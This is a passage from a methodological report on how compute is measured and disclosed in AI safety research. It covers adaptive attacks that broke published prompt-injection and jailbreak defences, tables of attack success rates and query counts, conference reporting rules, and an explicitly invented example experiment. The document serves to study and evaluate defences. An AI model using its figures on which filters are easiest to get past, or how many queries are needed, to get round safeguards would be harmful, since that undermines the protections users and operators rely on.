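Researchers in image recognition tried to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training years earlier. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter replaced the usual many-step search for each altered image with a single step from a random starting point. Others have used more compute instead. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model with about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples, that classified 83.9% of ordinary images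 correctly and 71% when an attacker could make tiny changes to them. Zaremba and colleagues think the compute required is a lesser problem than having to know in advance which changes an attacker might make. Howe and colleagues' results support this, since models trained against text added at the end of a prompt gained no reliable protection against text added at the beginning.

### Robustness and the attacker's budget

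A claim that a defence is robust holds only for the attacks and budgets tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of them, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Some of these defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working for a user.

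Nasr and colleagues describe the usual earlier tests only in general terms, as fixed lists of known attack prompts or generic optimisation attacks with "relatively low computational budgets". Their own budgets are more specific, but each type of attack has a different unit:

- An automated search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its candidates, eight at a time.
- A reinforcement-learning attack had 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample, and updated the attacker model between sessions.
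- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers set no overall limit on computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They argue that a defence doesn't provide real security if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in 24 hours. The jump in attack success rates from near zero to over 90% therefore combines the effects of larger budgets and of attacks designed for each defence, and the two can't be separated.

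The search results do show how many queries a successful attack needed. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents that use tools such as email. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, fixed prompt | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
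| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

A test with the fixed prompt would have made MELON and PIGuard look perfect. PIGuard did make attacks harder, by more than the attacker's median number of queries shows, because the median excludes scenarios that the search failed to break in 800 queries. But PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. MELON added seven queries to the attacker's median, and it may roughly double the computation because it runs the model a second time to check for hidden instructions.

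Changing the model helped more than some of the defences did. With no defence, GPT-5 Mini completed 72% of ordinary tasks, and the search succeeded 75% of the time with a median of 58 queries, which is higher than any median in the table.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries, but this figure excludes the queries of everyone who tried the same scenario and failed. Nasr and colleagues point out that the search had only one run per scenario and might have done much better with several.

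A robustness claim needs to state the attack, its budget and what the attacker knew about the defence. A later study can check the claim that "PIGuard stopped 29% of attacks by a search with up to 800 queries", but not the claim that "PIGuard has an attack success rate of 0%", although both describe the same defence on the same model.

### Reasoning as a defence

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models harder to attack. They gave the models no adversarial training for these tasks and plotted attack success against both the defender's reasoning compute and the attacker's resources.

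On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a misleading instruction inserted, the attack success rate often fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases it rose at first, perhaps because a model needs a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's instruction. Reasoning gave less protection against harmful requests, where it can be unclear whether an answer breaks the rules. Some attackers found wordings for these requests that kept working however long the model reasoned.

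The study measures attacker resources in whichever unit suits the attack: prompt length, number of queries, optimisation steps or the number of instructions inserted into a web page. Each plot shows how the balance between attacker and defender shifts for one attack, but the plots can't be combined into a single ratio between the two sides' resources.

Longer reasoning adds compute and delay to every request it applies to. In the formula, its training compute is zero and its compute per request is high. But it also improves ordinary answers. A developer who would have used it anyway gets the protection with no extra compute, while one who adds it only for safety should count all of its compute. Developers should note in the compute record which case applies.

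*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) confirms that extra reasoning makes open reasoning models more robust as long as the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the reasoning was exposed, more of it consistently made the models less robust, and the paper argues that hiding it may not fully solve the problem. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, for instance after adversarial training. If so, the two parts of the cost formula aren't independent, because such training makes each later unit of reasoning more useful.

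### The ratio of attacker's cost to defender's cost

A natural way to judge a defence is to divide what it costs attackers by what it costs the defender:

cost ratio = attacker's added cost / defender's added cost

A defence's added cost to the attacker or the defender is that side's cost with the defence minus its cost without it. Both added costs are measured in the same unit, such as dollars or FLOPs. If the attacker's added cost divided by the defender's is above 1, the defence adds more to the attacker's costs than to the defender's.

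The ratio of the attacker's added cost to the defender's depends heavily on what each cost covers. Suppose a filter raises the cost of obtaining one harmful answer from $1 to $5 and adds a hundredth of a cent to each request. Comparing one harmful answer with one request gives a ratio of 40,000. But if the service handles a billion requests, the filter costs $100,000, and if attackers want 1,000 harmful answers in that time, they pay an extra $4,000, so the ratio is 0.04. Both calculations are correct. The second better describes what each side spends, but it requires a guess about how many attacks there will be.

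Howe and colleagues' comparison of attack and defence has the same difficulty. For each model size, they plotted the compute needed to reach a 2% ASR against the compute used for adversarial training, on logarithmic scales. The slopes were all below 1, so doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41% more. Larger models shifted the curves in the defender's favour, and if this continued, attacks would eventually need more compute than the defence, but this is an extrapolation from models of at most 12 billion parameters.

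The defender's compute in these plots is the total for training, while the attacker's is for a single input. Attacking a thousand inputs takes a thousand times the plotted amount, but a single training run protects against every attacker. The point where the two amounts are equal therefore has no special meaning. The slope is more informative, since it doesn't change when the attacker's compute is multiplied by a constant number of inputs.

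Reusable attacks cause the opposite error. A ratio that counts all the compute used to find a universal jailbreak makes the defence look much stronger than it is, because anyone can copy the jailbreak without repeating the search. The ratio also depends on the attack. The extra safety training that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested slightly increased the compute needed for their template attack but reduced it for gradient search, so the ratio would be positive for the template attack and negative for gradient search. Since attackers can choose their method, researchers should use the ratio for the successful attack that needs the least compute, though they may not have found that attack yet.

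Because the ratio divides by the defence's compute, a probe that uses very little compute can have a huge ratio even if it adds only a few queries to an attack. The ratio also leaves out wrongful refusals, so a defence that refused every request would score extremely well while using almost no compute.

A defence can be a good investment even when the ratio of the attacker's added cost to the defender's cost is low, because the harm it prevents may be worth far more than either side spends. Researchers can help readers work out this ratio for their own traffic by publishing the attacker's cost per success with and without the defence, the defender's training cost and cost per request, and the refusal rate on harmless requests.

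## What reporting rules ask for and what papers disclose

To compare two defences, a reader needs to know the attacker's budget, the number of calls to each model and the computation the defence adds to every request. Conferences are well placed to require these figures, because machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at a handful of them. Most large conferences have rules about compute, but the rules suit papers about training a model much better than papers about attacking one.

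### Conference checklists

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected the rules of eight conferences as they stood in 2024 and 2025. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist. Its guidelines for the item on compute cover:

- the type of worker (CPU or GPU), whether it belongs to an internal cluster or a cloud provider, and its memory and storage
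- the compute for each experimental run, and an estimate of the total
- whether the whole project took more compute than the experiments in the paper, for example because of preliminary or failed runs

As worded, the last point lets authors answer "yes" without giving an amount. They can also answer "no" to the whole item if they give a reason.

ICML asks authors who ran experiments whether they stated the amount of compute and the type of resources. ICLR and COLM, a conference on language models, don't require authors to report compute, although authors can describe it in a reproducibility statement. Four natural language processing conferences, ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL, share a checklist that covers the number of parameters in the models, the total computational budget, such as GPU-hours, and the computing infrastructure.

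The NeurIPS item works reasonably well for researchers who attack a model on their own GPUs. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, gave the GPU type, its memory and the hours per run.

The reporting item works badly for attacks on commercial models. He and colleagues' repeated-sampling attack made about 12,800 calls to GPT-4o. Somebody could run a similar attack from a laptop and truthfully report one CPU, 16 GB of memory and a few hours per run. That would answer every part of the item without telling readers anything about the calls. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about NLP research in general in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. A study that uses only APIs may depend on a lot of computation without reporting any hardware, so it should not be considered compute-free.

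### CVPR's compute form

The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) introduced a separate Compute Reporting Form in 2026. Every submission had to include one, and CVPR received 16,092 submissions that year. But CVPR made only two of the form's main sections mandatory:

| Section | Status | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Hardware | Mandatory | Processor and GPU models, number of GPUs, memory, storage, type of infrastructure |
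| 2. Task and compute | Optional | GPU and CPU hours or FLOPs for the authors' method, and its performance beside the strongest baseline's |
| 3. Additional details | Optional | Total development compute, broken down by activity |
| 4. Logs | Optional | Anonymised records from experiment-tracking software |
| 5. Sign-off | Mandatory | Confirmation that the information is accurate, with space for comments |

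CVPR later clarified that authors could opt out of even the hardware section. Those who couldn't or preferred not to report their compute should submit the form and explain why in the comments, with reasons such as lack of time, proprietary constraints or competitive considerations.

The mandatory part of CVPR's form can contain very little information. One completed copy, for an object-detection paper at a 2026 workshop, lists one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory on a shared cluster and an unknown storage type. The optional fields for hours, FLOPs and development compute are blank.

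Section 3 is the most thorough request for development compute in any of these rules. It divides the total hours among training, fine-tuning, distillation, hyperparameter search (trying out settings), ablations (runs that remove part of a method to measure its effect), development that uses only inference, and failed experiments. It also has a field for the number of configurations tested in the search and the ablations. Readers would learn far more about hidden tuning from an attack paper with this section filled in than from the NeurIPS item.

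CVPR mainly wanted to learn how resources differ between research groups. Reviewers and area chairs don't see the forms. CVPR publishes only aggregated results and deletes the links between forms and papers six months after the conference. The programme chairs may report whether hardware correlates with review scores and decisions. Readers can see a paper's form only if its authors publish their copy, as the workshop authors did.

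CVPR promised to present highlights at the conference in June 2026 and release a full report afterwards. According to an attendee's newsletter, *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), the main finding presented in June was that acceptance correlated strongly with the number of GPUs. The newsletter doesn't report the size of the correlation or whether it was adjusted for other differences between the papers.

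It is unclear whether the form will continue. CVPR's summary of what is new for 2027 doesn't mention it. The summary's reasons for rejecting a paper without full review include a missing statement on the use of language models, but not a missing compute form. The form could easily have been left out because it hasn't changed, although the summary does include a submission limit that continues from 2026.

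### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market, and it doesn't impose duties on people just for writing a paper. Annex XI requires these companies to document, among other things, the computational resources used for training (such as the number of FLOPs), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A company that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used.

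Companies must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs pose such a risk.

Annex XI also covers the number of parameters, which researchers need to estimate the FLOPs in a call to a closed model. The authorities could therefore make this estimate even though researchers can't.

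For models with systemic risk, the Act also requires the company to describe how it evaluated the model and, where applicable, how it carried out adversarial testing. It doesn't specifically require the company to report the compute used for either. The European Commission's guidelines exclude compute used for evaluations and red-teaming from training compute. A company could therefore fully comply without recording how much compute its safety tests used.

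### What the rules leave out

The table lists six things that readers need from an attack or defence paper and shows whether each set of rules asks for them. "Partly" means that the rules don't ask for the information separately, but a careful author could include it in an answer.

| Information | NeurIPS | ICML and the NLP conferences | CVPR, mandatory | CVPR, optional | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
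| Budget for each method | Partly, as compute per run | No | No | Partly, for the authors' method only | No |
| Compute for tuning baselines | Partly, within the total | Partly, within the total | No | Partly, within hyperparameter search | No |
| Target, attacker and judge calls | No | No | No | No | No |
| API tokens | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cost per success | No | No | No | No, but a related ratio | No |
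| A defence's running overhead | No | No | No | Partly, as inference compute | No |

None of the columns includes calls or tokens. For an attack on a commercial model, these are the easiest figures to collect and often the only direct measure of the attack's compute. The rules and the Frontier Model Forum's guidance focus on training or on researchers' own hardware. Raza and colleagues propose a newer scheme for open models that covers GPU-hours, the estimation method, water use, the carbon intensity of the electricity and the models each new one is derived from. It also includes standard measurements of energy per query, which could show a defence's overhead if taken with and without the defence. The scheme doesn't cover an attacker's budget or calls.

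CVPR's optional sections come closest to what an attack paper needs, but authors with several models or baselines report only the strongest of each. He et al. compared 11 attacks on five main targets, and the form would have room for only one attack, one baseline and one set of results. The form also has a field for the baseline's performance but none for its compute, so it couldn't show that one method had 392 tries and the other had one.

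The form's FLOP formula for inference is also wrong for attacks. It multiplies the FLOPs in one forward pass by the number of test samples, which is right for an image classifier because it makes one pass per image. GCG at its default settings makes 256,000 forward passes per request, so for 200 requests the formula gives 200 passes instead of about 51 million. The form does include a reminder that one multiply-add is about two FLOPs.

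The form measures efficiency as compute divided by the percentage improvement over the baseline, rather than as cost per success. In its example, a method uses 1,000 hours and improves a score by 58.55%, or about 17 hours for each 1% of improvement. The description of CVPR's efficiency awards, however, divides compute by "accuracy point gained". The two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders.

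Suppose two attacks take 100 GPU-hours each. One raises the attack success rate on a weak target from 80% to 92%, and the other raises it on a strong target from 2% to 6%. The first takes 8.3 GPU-hours per percentage point gained and the second takes 25, so the first looks three times as efficient. Relative to the baseline, however, the improvements are 15% and 200%, so the first attack takes 6.7 GPU-hours per percent of improvement and the second takes 0.5.

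Neither version accounts for the baseline's compute. An attack that uses 100 GPU-hours gets the same efficiency score whether the baseline it beat used one GPU-hour or 1,000.

### An audit of foundation-model papers

Hao and colleagues also examined how often papers disclose compute information. They used keywords to find 5,889 papers about foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) among the 34,828 accepted at the eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to extract compute details from each paper. The model found the number of GPUs in 16.5% of the papers, the GPU type in 24.2% and the inference time in 12.9%.

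These percentages are uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper gives almost the same two figures for different items, 16.8% for GPU type and 24.7% for GPU memory. Those figures are shares of 6,517 papers, including ones that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew. The extraction prompt listed specific GPU types but left out the H100, one of the main chips for AI work by 2024. Some papers had no GPUs to report because they used other processors or only an API.

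To check the results, Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, and two researchers read the papers themselves:

| | Number of GPUs | GPU type | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers whose authors gave the information in the survey | 288 | 292 | 281 |
| Papers said to contain the information | 172 | 141 | 249 |
| Stated missing rate | 59.7% | 48.3% | 88.6% |

The middle row is almost certainly the number of papers that lacked the information, because dividing it by the top row gives exactly the missing rates in the bottom row. Otherwise, more papers would have given GPU-hours than named the GPU, which would be strange. If the row counts missing information, 116 papers gave the number of GPUs, 151 gave the type and only 32 gave GPU-hours. Hao and colleagues also say that GPT-4o mini found 116 GPU counts, which matches the first figure.

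The difference affects how far we can trust the automated figures. Read literally, the row means that people found 172 GPU counts and the model found 116, so the model missed about a third. The true share of all the papers that give a GPU count might then be about 25% instead of 16.5%. If the row instead counts missing information, nothing suggests that the model missed so many. Either way, most papers didn't say how many GPUs they used.

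The survey also suggests that papers often understate hardware even when they report it. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number of GPUs with the authors' survey answer. The answer was higher for 65 papers (46%), lower for 21 (15%) and the same for 54 (39%). Some respondents explained that the extra GPUs ran experiments that weren't in the final paper. Others had used several clusters and reported only the one that ran the largest set of experiments. The respondents were volunteers who received a $20 gift card, so they may not be typical.

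### Hardware without hours

Chen and colleagues examined a larger set of papers with a narrower range of subjects. They extracted GPU models and counts from 13,921 papers at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2020 and 2025, and tested their method on 400 hand-labelled papers. The share of papers that named a GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share that also gave the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%.

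These figures describe capacity. To see whether they could also estimate consumption, Chen and colleagues sampled 240 papers that reported GPU use, 15 from each of 16 combinations of conference and year. They checked each paper for any sign of consumption, such as running time, the number of runs or the number of tokens. Of the 240 papers, 92 (38.3%) included at least one, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

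The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the check covered only the passages about GPUs that software had extracted, not the whole papers. But the test was lenient, since a paper passed even if it gave only the number of runs, which isn't enough to calculate GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues found the information too varied to combine into a common measure.

About half of the 13,921 papers named a GPU model. If 38.3% of those gave some indication of how much compute they used, that would be about 19% of all papers. This estimate is rough, partly because the audit weighted each of the 16 combinations equally, regardless of how many papers it contained.

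Chen and colleagues found GPU models in 49.6% of papers overall, twice the rate Hao and colleagues found for GPU types. The two groups studied different years and subjects, but differences in their methods probably also explain some of the gap. Chen and colleagues searched short passages one at a time and accepted any GPU they could match to a catalogue. An exact disclosure rate therefore depends partly on the extraction method. The rise over time is more reliable because it comes from a single method.

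There is much less evidence about released models. Raza and colleagues examined ten releases on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Four reported GPU-hours and one reported energy use. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share that reported GPU-hours could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

None of these audits measures disclosure in safety papers separately. Hao and colleagues have a "security" category that includes adversarial robustness, but they use it to compare amounts of hardware and don't report its disclosure rate. Safety papers could disclose more than average, since some include query counts in their method, or less, since many test attacks on commercial models and have no hardware to report. Checking 240 attack and defence papers for the six items in the table of omissions would give each disclosure rate to within about six percentage points.

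### GPUs, acceptance and citations

If compute helps researchers get papers accepted, published methods may have succeeded partly because of how many experiments the researchers ran. That would strengthen the case for reporting compute.

Hao and colleagues state that greater access to GPUs is associated with higher acceptance rates at the eight conferences. Their direct evidence comes from ICLR alone, because the other conferences don't publish their rejected papers. Rejected ICLR papers used fewer GPUs on average and had smaller teams, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were "very similar". A few papers that used very large clusters can make the averages differ a lot even when the distributions are similar. Among accepted papers, the median was four GPUs and the mean was 46.

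The CVPR newsletter reports a much stronger link. It suggests that groups with more GPUs can run more experiments and so have more chances to find something that works. This is plausible, but the mandatory part of the form can't be used to test it because it records hardware, not the number of experiments. The optional section on development compute could provide a test if enough authors filled it in.

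Among published papers, computing power is only weakly linked to influence. Chen and colleagues ranked papers by the peak speed of the largest set of GPUs each reported. Between 2020 and 2023, the top 20% of papers each year accounted for 84% to 90% of this computing power but only 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards. Of these top papers, 14.5% were in the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others.

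After adjusting for topic, conference, year and team size, Chen and colleagues found that papers using ten times as much computing power ranked 3.5 percentage points higher by citations within their topic and year. Adding computing power to their model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in rankings. When they used a different citation ranking, the difference was 1.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

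Compute can have a strong link with acceptance and a weak one with citations because the citation study includes only accepted papers. If ordinary ideas need a lot of compute to be accepted and excellent ones don't, accepted papers that used little compute will tend to have better ideas, which would hide some of the benefit of compute. Peak speed also measures the hardware's capacity, not how much of it was used.

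### The burden on authors

Authors already have many forms to fill in, and compute records can be tedious to reconstruct. CVPR estimated that its mandatory sections would take five minutes and the compute section another 10 to 15. Across 16,092 submissions, the mandatory sections would take about 1,340 hours of researchers' time, and adding the compute section would bring the total to between 4,000 and 5,400 hours. That is a lot for a form that few readers will ever see, but 15 to 20 minutes is very little for an individual project, since the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted 123 days.

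Compute is much easier to report if authors record it as they work. CVPR issued its clarification three weeks before the deadline and acknowledged that some authors might not have time to gather detailed data. Authors could estimate compute from cloud bills, cluster logs or training time multiplied by the number of GPUs. Raza and colleagues would have software record most of the information automatically, and they would accept approximate figures. Researchers who limit an attack to 100 calls have to count the calls anyway, but failed runs and tuning take more effort to report.

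Raza and colleagues also try to estimate the benefit. They suggest that if developers could see the compute behind existing versions of Llama 3, they would avoid repeating work and reduce redundant compute by 15% to 30%. This estimate is hypothetical, and the figures accompanying it seem inconsistent. They put the compute for all the derived models at 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours used for the original training. But the 146 derived models they mention, at no more than 500 GPU-hours each, would take at most 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1% of the original. Thousands of undocumented models might make up the difference. Fair comparison is a stronger reason to report compute in safety research than savings of this kind.

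### Confidentiality

Companies may not want competitors to know how much hardware they have or how large their models are. CVPR responded by letting authors opt out, aggregating the results and deleting identifying links. However, its guidelines mention only a separate Compute Reporting Committee as having access to the data, while its clarification says the programme chairs have access. Both rule out reviewers and area chairs, but an author with trade secrets would want to know exactly who else can see the data.

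An opt-out could bias the data if companies use it more than universities do. Chen and colleagues tested for a similar bias in NLP papers. After adjusting for year, conference and topic, papers with industry authors were 0.9 percentage points less likely to name a GPU model, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 points less likely to 2.7 points more likely. This gives little sign that companies leave out their hardware more often, but they may still disclose less about hours or costs, which the test didn't cover.

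Secrecy protects authors, but readers can't use an aggregated report to compare two attacks. Most of the information readers need isn't very sensitive. A company that tests its own model can publish the number of calls and tokens without revealing the model's size or hardware. If it considers the FLOPs confidential, it can say so and report the rest.

### Bias against poorer or richer groups

Reviewers might ask for larger experiments that a group can't afford if they see that it used one GPU for a weekend, or dismiss a result as a product of money if they see that it took 100,000 GPU-hours. Hardware details can also reveal who wrote an anonymous paper, since few groups have thousands of GPUs.

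Conferences have tried two ways to limit how a paper's compute use affects its review. COLM tells reviewers that most researchers lack access to large-scale compute, and that limiting some questions to the few laboratories that have it would stifle innovation. It accepts the risk that some small-scale results won't hold at larger scales. ACL and EMNLP similarly tell reviewers not to penalise simpler methods. CVPR instead withholds compute disclosures from reviewers and states that it doesn't penalise heavy use of compute.

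Reviewers of attack papers need to see some compute figures, because the budget is part of the result. They can't object to a comparison between a method given 392 tries and a method given one if they don't know about the difference. The number of tries per request also reveals little about a group's wealth. A conference could show reviewers each method's budget and withhold the hardware and the project's total compute until after the decision.

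### Efficiency awards and the quality of tests

Reporting may also encourage researchers to value low compute over good work. CVPR gives awards for efficiency as well as for transparency. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *CVPR Compute Transparency Champion Award* (2026) lists a team that won the transparency award. The efficiency awards don't affect acceptance, and CVPR compares papers only within the same type of task. This limits the harm, but a ratio of compute to improvement could still reward the wrong thing in safety research.

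In Nasr and colleagues' results, for example, the PIGuard filter lowered the attack success rate by 30 percentage points against a fixed attack prompt and by 29 points against an adaptive search. The fixed-prompt test used far fewer queries, so it would look much better on a measure of compute per point of improvement, but only the adaptive test showed that attackers could usually get past the filter.

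An award for an efficient defence should count the compute needed to train and run the defence, but not the compute used to attack it. The award committee should also require every defence to be tested against attacks with the same minimum compute budget. Without these rules, candidates could win most easily by testing their defences less.

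## Writing and checking a compute record

Software can collect most of a compute record while an experiment runs, but only if researchers decide beforehand what to log. Otherwise they have to reconstruct the record from invoices and memory.

### From budget to published log

Before running an experiment, researchers should write down the requests, the judge, the largest budget each method may use and the stopping rule. A typical rule is to stop at the first response the judge classifies as harmful, or after 20 target calls. The plan should also cover crashes and timeouts. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), a study of the written instructions given to AI agents, counts every timeout as a failure. That is reasonable if the method was slow, but if the network went down, it is fairer to rerun the request and count the compute of both runs.

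One run at the largest budget usually gives the results for all smaller budgets, as long as the log records the call at which each request first succeeded. But a method that plans its search around the budget needs a separate run at each budget.

Each method, including the baselines, then gets the same tuning allowance. Otherwise, some of the difference in attack success rate (ASR) will come from unequal tuning. The allowance needs to be a fixed amount of something every method uses, such as 1,000 target calls or four GPU-hours, and the tuning uses requests outside the test set. When the experiment includes a defence, the attacks need to use part of their allowance to tune against it, or the test isn't adaptive.

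During the experiment, the software should write one line for every model call. Each line should include the request's ID, the method, the model's role (target, attacker, judge or filter), the time, the input and output tokens, and the outcome, including refusals, blocked answers and errors. Researchers should keep the lines for failed requests. The cluster's job scheduler can supply the GPU type and hours.

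The main result is a curve of ASR against budget, with a margin of error. Bootstrapping is a simple way to calculate that margin. A program draws a new set of requests at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the curves. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the values at each budget form the interval. He et al. used the same draw for every attack, which is right because a draw with many hard requests lowers all the curves together. To compare two attacks, researchers can calculate the difference in ASR in each draw and report an interval for that difference.

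When an experiment runs each task several times, the confidence interval should come from resampling tasks. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* ran each of 40 tasks three times, averaged the runs for each task, and resampled the 40 tasks. Resampling the 120 runs as if they were independent would have made the interval too narrow.

The last step is to publish the raw log, except for details that would help someone repeat a harmful attack.

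### A proposed record

The record proposed here combines the practices discussed so far. It is not a standard, and no conference or regulator has adopted it. The required part is short, and most of it comes directly from the log.

| Required field | Comparison that fails without it |
| --- | --- |
| Exact models, versions and numerical precision, with the dates of the runs | Two results for a model that may have changed in between |
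| Budget and stopping rule for each method | The ASRs of any two attacks |
| ASR at several budgets, with intervals and the number of requests | Two attacks whose curves cross, or whose difference could be chance |
| Target, attacker, judge and filter calls, including those for failed requests | An attack that relies on target calls and one that relies on an attacker model |
| Input and output tokens for each model | Attacks with short and long texts, or costs at old and new prices |
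| Tuning allowance for each method | A new method and its baselines |
| GPU type and GPU-hours, or "none" for an experiment that uses only APIs | The machine time two groups needed |
| For a defence: training compute, added compute and delay per request, and harmless requests refused | A filter and retraining, or a strict defence and a lenient one |
| Activities left out or unknown | Two totals with different boundaries |

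The optional fields matter for narrower questions:

| Optional field | Comparison that fails without it |
| --- | --- |
| FLOPs for each model, with the formula | Attacks that use gradients and attacks that don't |
| Kilowatt-hours, how they were obtained, and the PUE | Energy use on different types of GPU |
| Money, with the source and date of the prices | The cost of an attack and an attacker's means |
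| Wall-clock time and the number of parallel calls | The speed of an attack and of a defender's response |
| Compute for development and abandoned runs | Using an existing attack and inventing a new one |
| Hours and experience of the people involved | Handwritten and automated attacks |
| Calls that the provider blocked | A conspicuous attack and a discreet one |
| Results from several random seeds | A better method and a lucky run |

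Tokens and money need separate fields because either can be a poor guide to the other. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens per task as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much. The money field also has to state where the prices came from. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran open-weight models on the researchers' own GPUs but priced them at API providers' rates. Those prices help readers who would rent the models through an API, but they don't show what the researchers spent.

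### An invented experiment

Every number in this example is invented. Researchers test two attacks on an 8B open-weight model, with and without a filter. The first attack, Sampler, tries random variations of a prompt. The second, Rewriter, calls a 7B attacker model three times for each target call. The filter is a 1B model that reads every prompt and answer, and the judge is an 8B model. All four models have 16-bit weights and run on one L40S GPU.

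Each of the 200 harmful requests is allowed at most 20 target calls. The attack on a request stops at the first response that the judge classifies as harmful. Each attack gets four GPU-hours of tuning, half of them with the filter in place.

| ASR within | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampler | 10% | 33% | 49% | 60% ± 7 |
| Sampler, with filter | 2% | 7% | 12.5% | 20% ± 6 |
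| Rewriter | 25% | 58% | 69% | 75% ± 6 |
| Rewriter, with filter | 8% | 23% | 34% | 45% ± 7 |

On average, a target call has 100 input tokens and 300 output tokens. An attacker call has 500 input and 100 output tokens, and a judge call has 790 input and 10 output tokens. The filter reads 400 tokens and returns only a score. The FLOPs come from the standard estimate of two per parameter per token.

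| | Sampler | Sampler, with filter | Rewriter | Rewriter, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes | 120 | 40 | 150 | 90 |
| Target calls | 2,320 | 3,560 | 1,600 | 2,830 |
| Attacker calls | 0 | 0 | 4,800 | 8,490 |
| Filter calls | 0 | 3,560 | 0 | 2,830 |
| Judge calls | 2,320 | 3,560 | 1,600 | 2,830 |
| Tokens, all models | 2.8 million | 5.7 million | 4.8 million | 9.6 million |
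| Target TFLOPs | 14,848 | 22,784 | 10,240 | 18,112 |
| Attacker TFLOPs | 0 | 0 | 40,320 | 71,316 |
| Filter TFLOPs | 0 | 2,848 | 0 | 2,264 |
| Judge TFLOPs | 29,696 | 45,568 | 20,480 | 36,224 |
| Total TFLOPs | 44,544 | 71,200 | 71,040 | 127,916 |
| GPU-hours | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Energy (estimated) | 0.5 kWh | 0.8 kWh | 1.0 kWh | 1.8 kWh |
| GPU rental at $1.20 an hour | $1.20 | $1.92 | $2.40 | $4.32 |

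The energy estimate assumes 250 watts for the GPU, 150 watts for the rest of the machine and a PUE of 1.25, which comes to 0.5 kWh per GPU-hour.

The whole project took 25 GPU-hours:

| Activity | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Four main runs | 8.2 |
| Tuning Sampler | 4.0 |
| Tuning Rewriter | 4.0 |
| Training the filter | 6.0 |
| Checking harmless requests | 0.3 |
| Abandoned runs | 2.5 |
| Total | 25.0 |

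That is 12.5 kWh and $30 of GPU rental. The main runs account for only a third of it.

The filter adds 0.8 TFLOPs to the 6.4 that the target uses per request, an overhead of 12.5%, and delays each answer by 0.2 seconds. It also raises the number of refusals on 500 harmless requests from 6 to 11. The record leaves out the original training of the four models, and the researchers' working hours are unknown. A real record would also include the exact model names and the dates.

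Which attack is better depends on the resource you compare. Rewriter has the higher ASR at every budget in the table and uses fewer target calls, but it takes about twice as many GPU-hours. The dollar cost also depends on the source of the prices. At an API price of $0.20 per million tokens, the Sampler run without the filter would cost $0.56 instead of $1.20.

### Cost per success

The cost per success is the total cost, including failures, divided by the number of successes:

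cost per success = total cost / successes

Suppose an attack succeeds on k of n requests. If a successful request costs s on average and a failed one costs f, the total is k · s + (n − k) · f. Dividing by k gives

cost per success = s + f · (n − k) / k

An average over successful requests alone gives only s and omits the second term, which grows quickly as successes become rare. In the invented experiment, a failed request always takes 20 target calls, so Sampler without the filter needs 6 + 20 × 80/120 = 19.3 target calls per success.

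| | Target calls, successful requests only | Target calls per success | GPU rental per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampler | 6 | 19.3 | 1.0 cents |
| Sampler, with filter | 9 | 89.0 | 4.8 cents |
| Rewriter | 4 | 10.7 | 1.6 cents |
| Rewriter, with filter | 7 | 31.4 | 4.8 cents |

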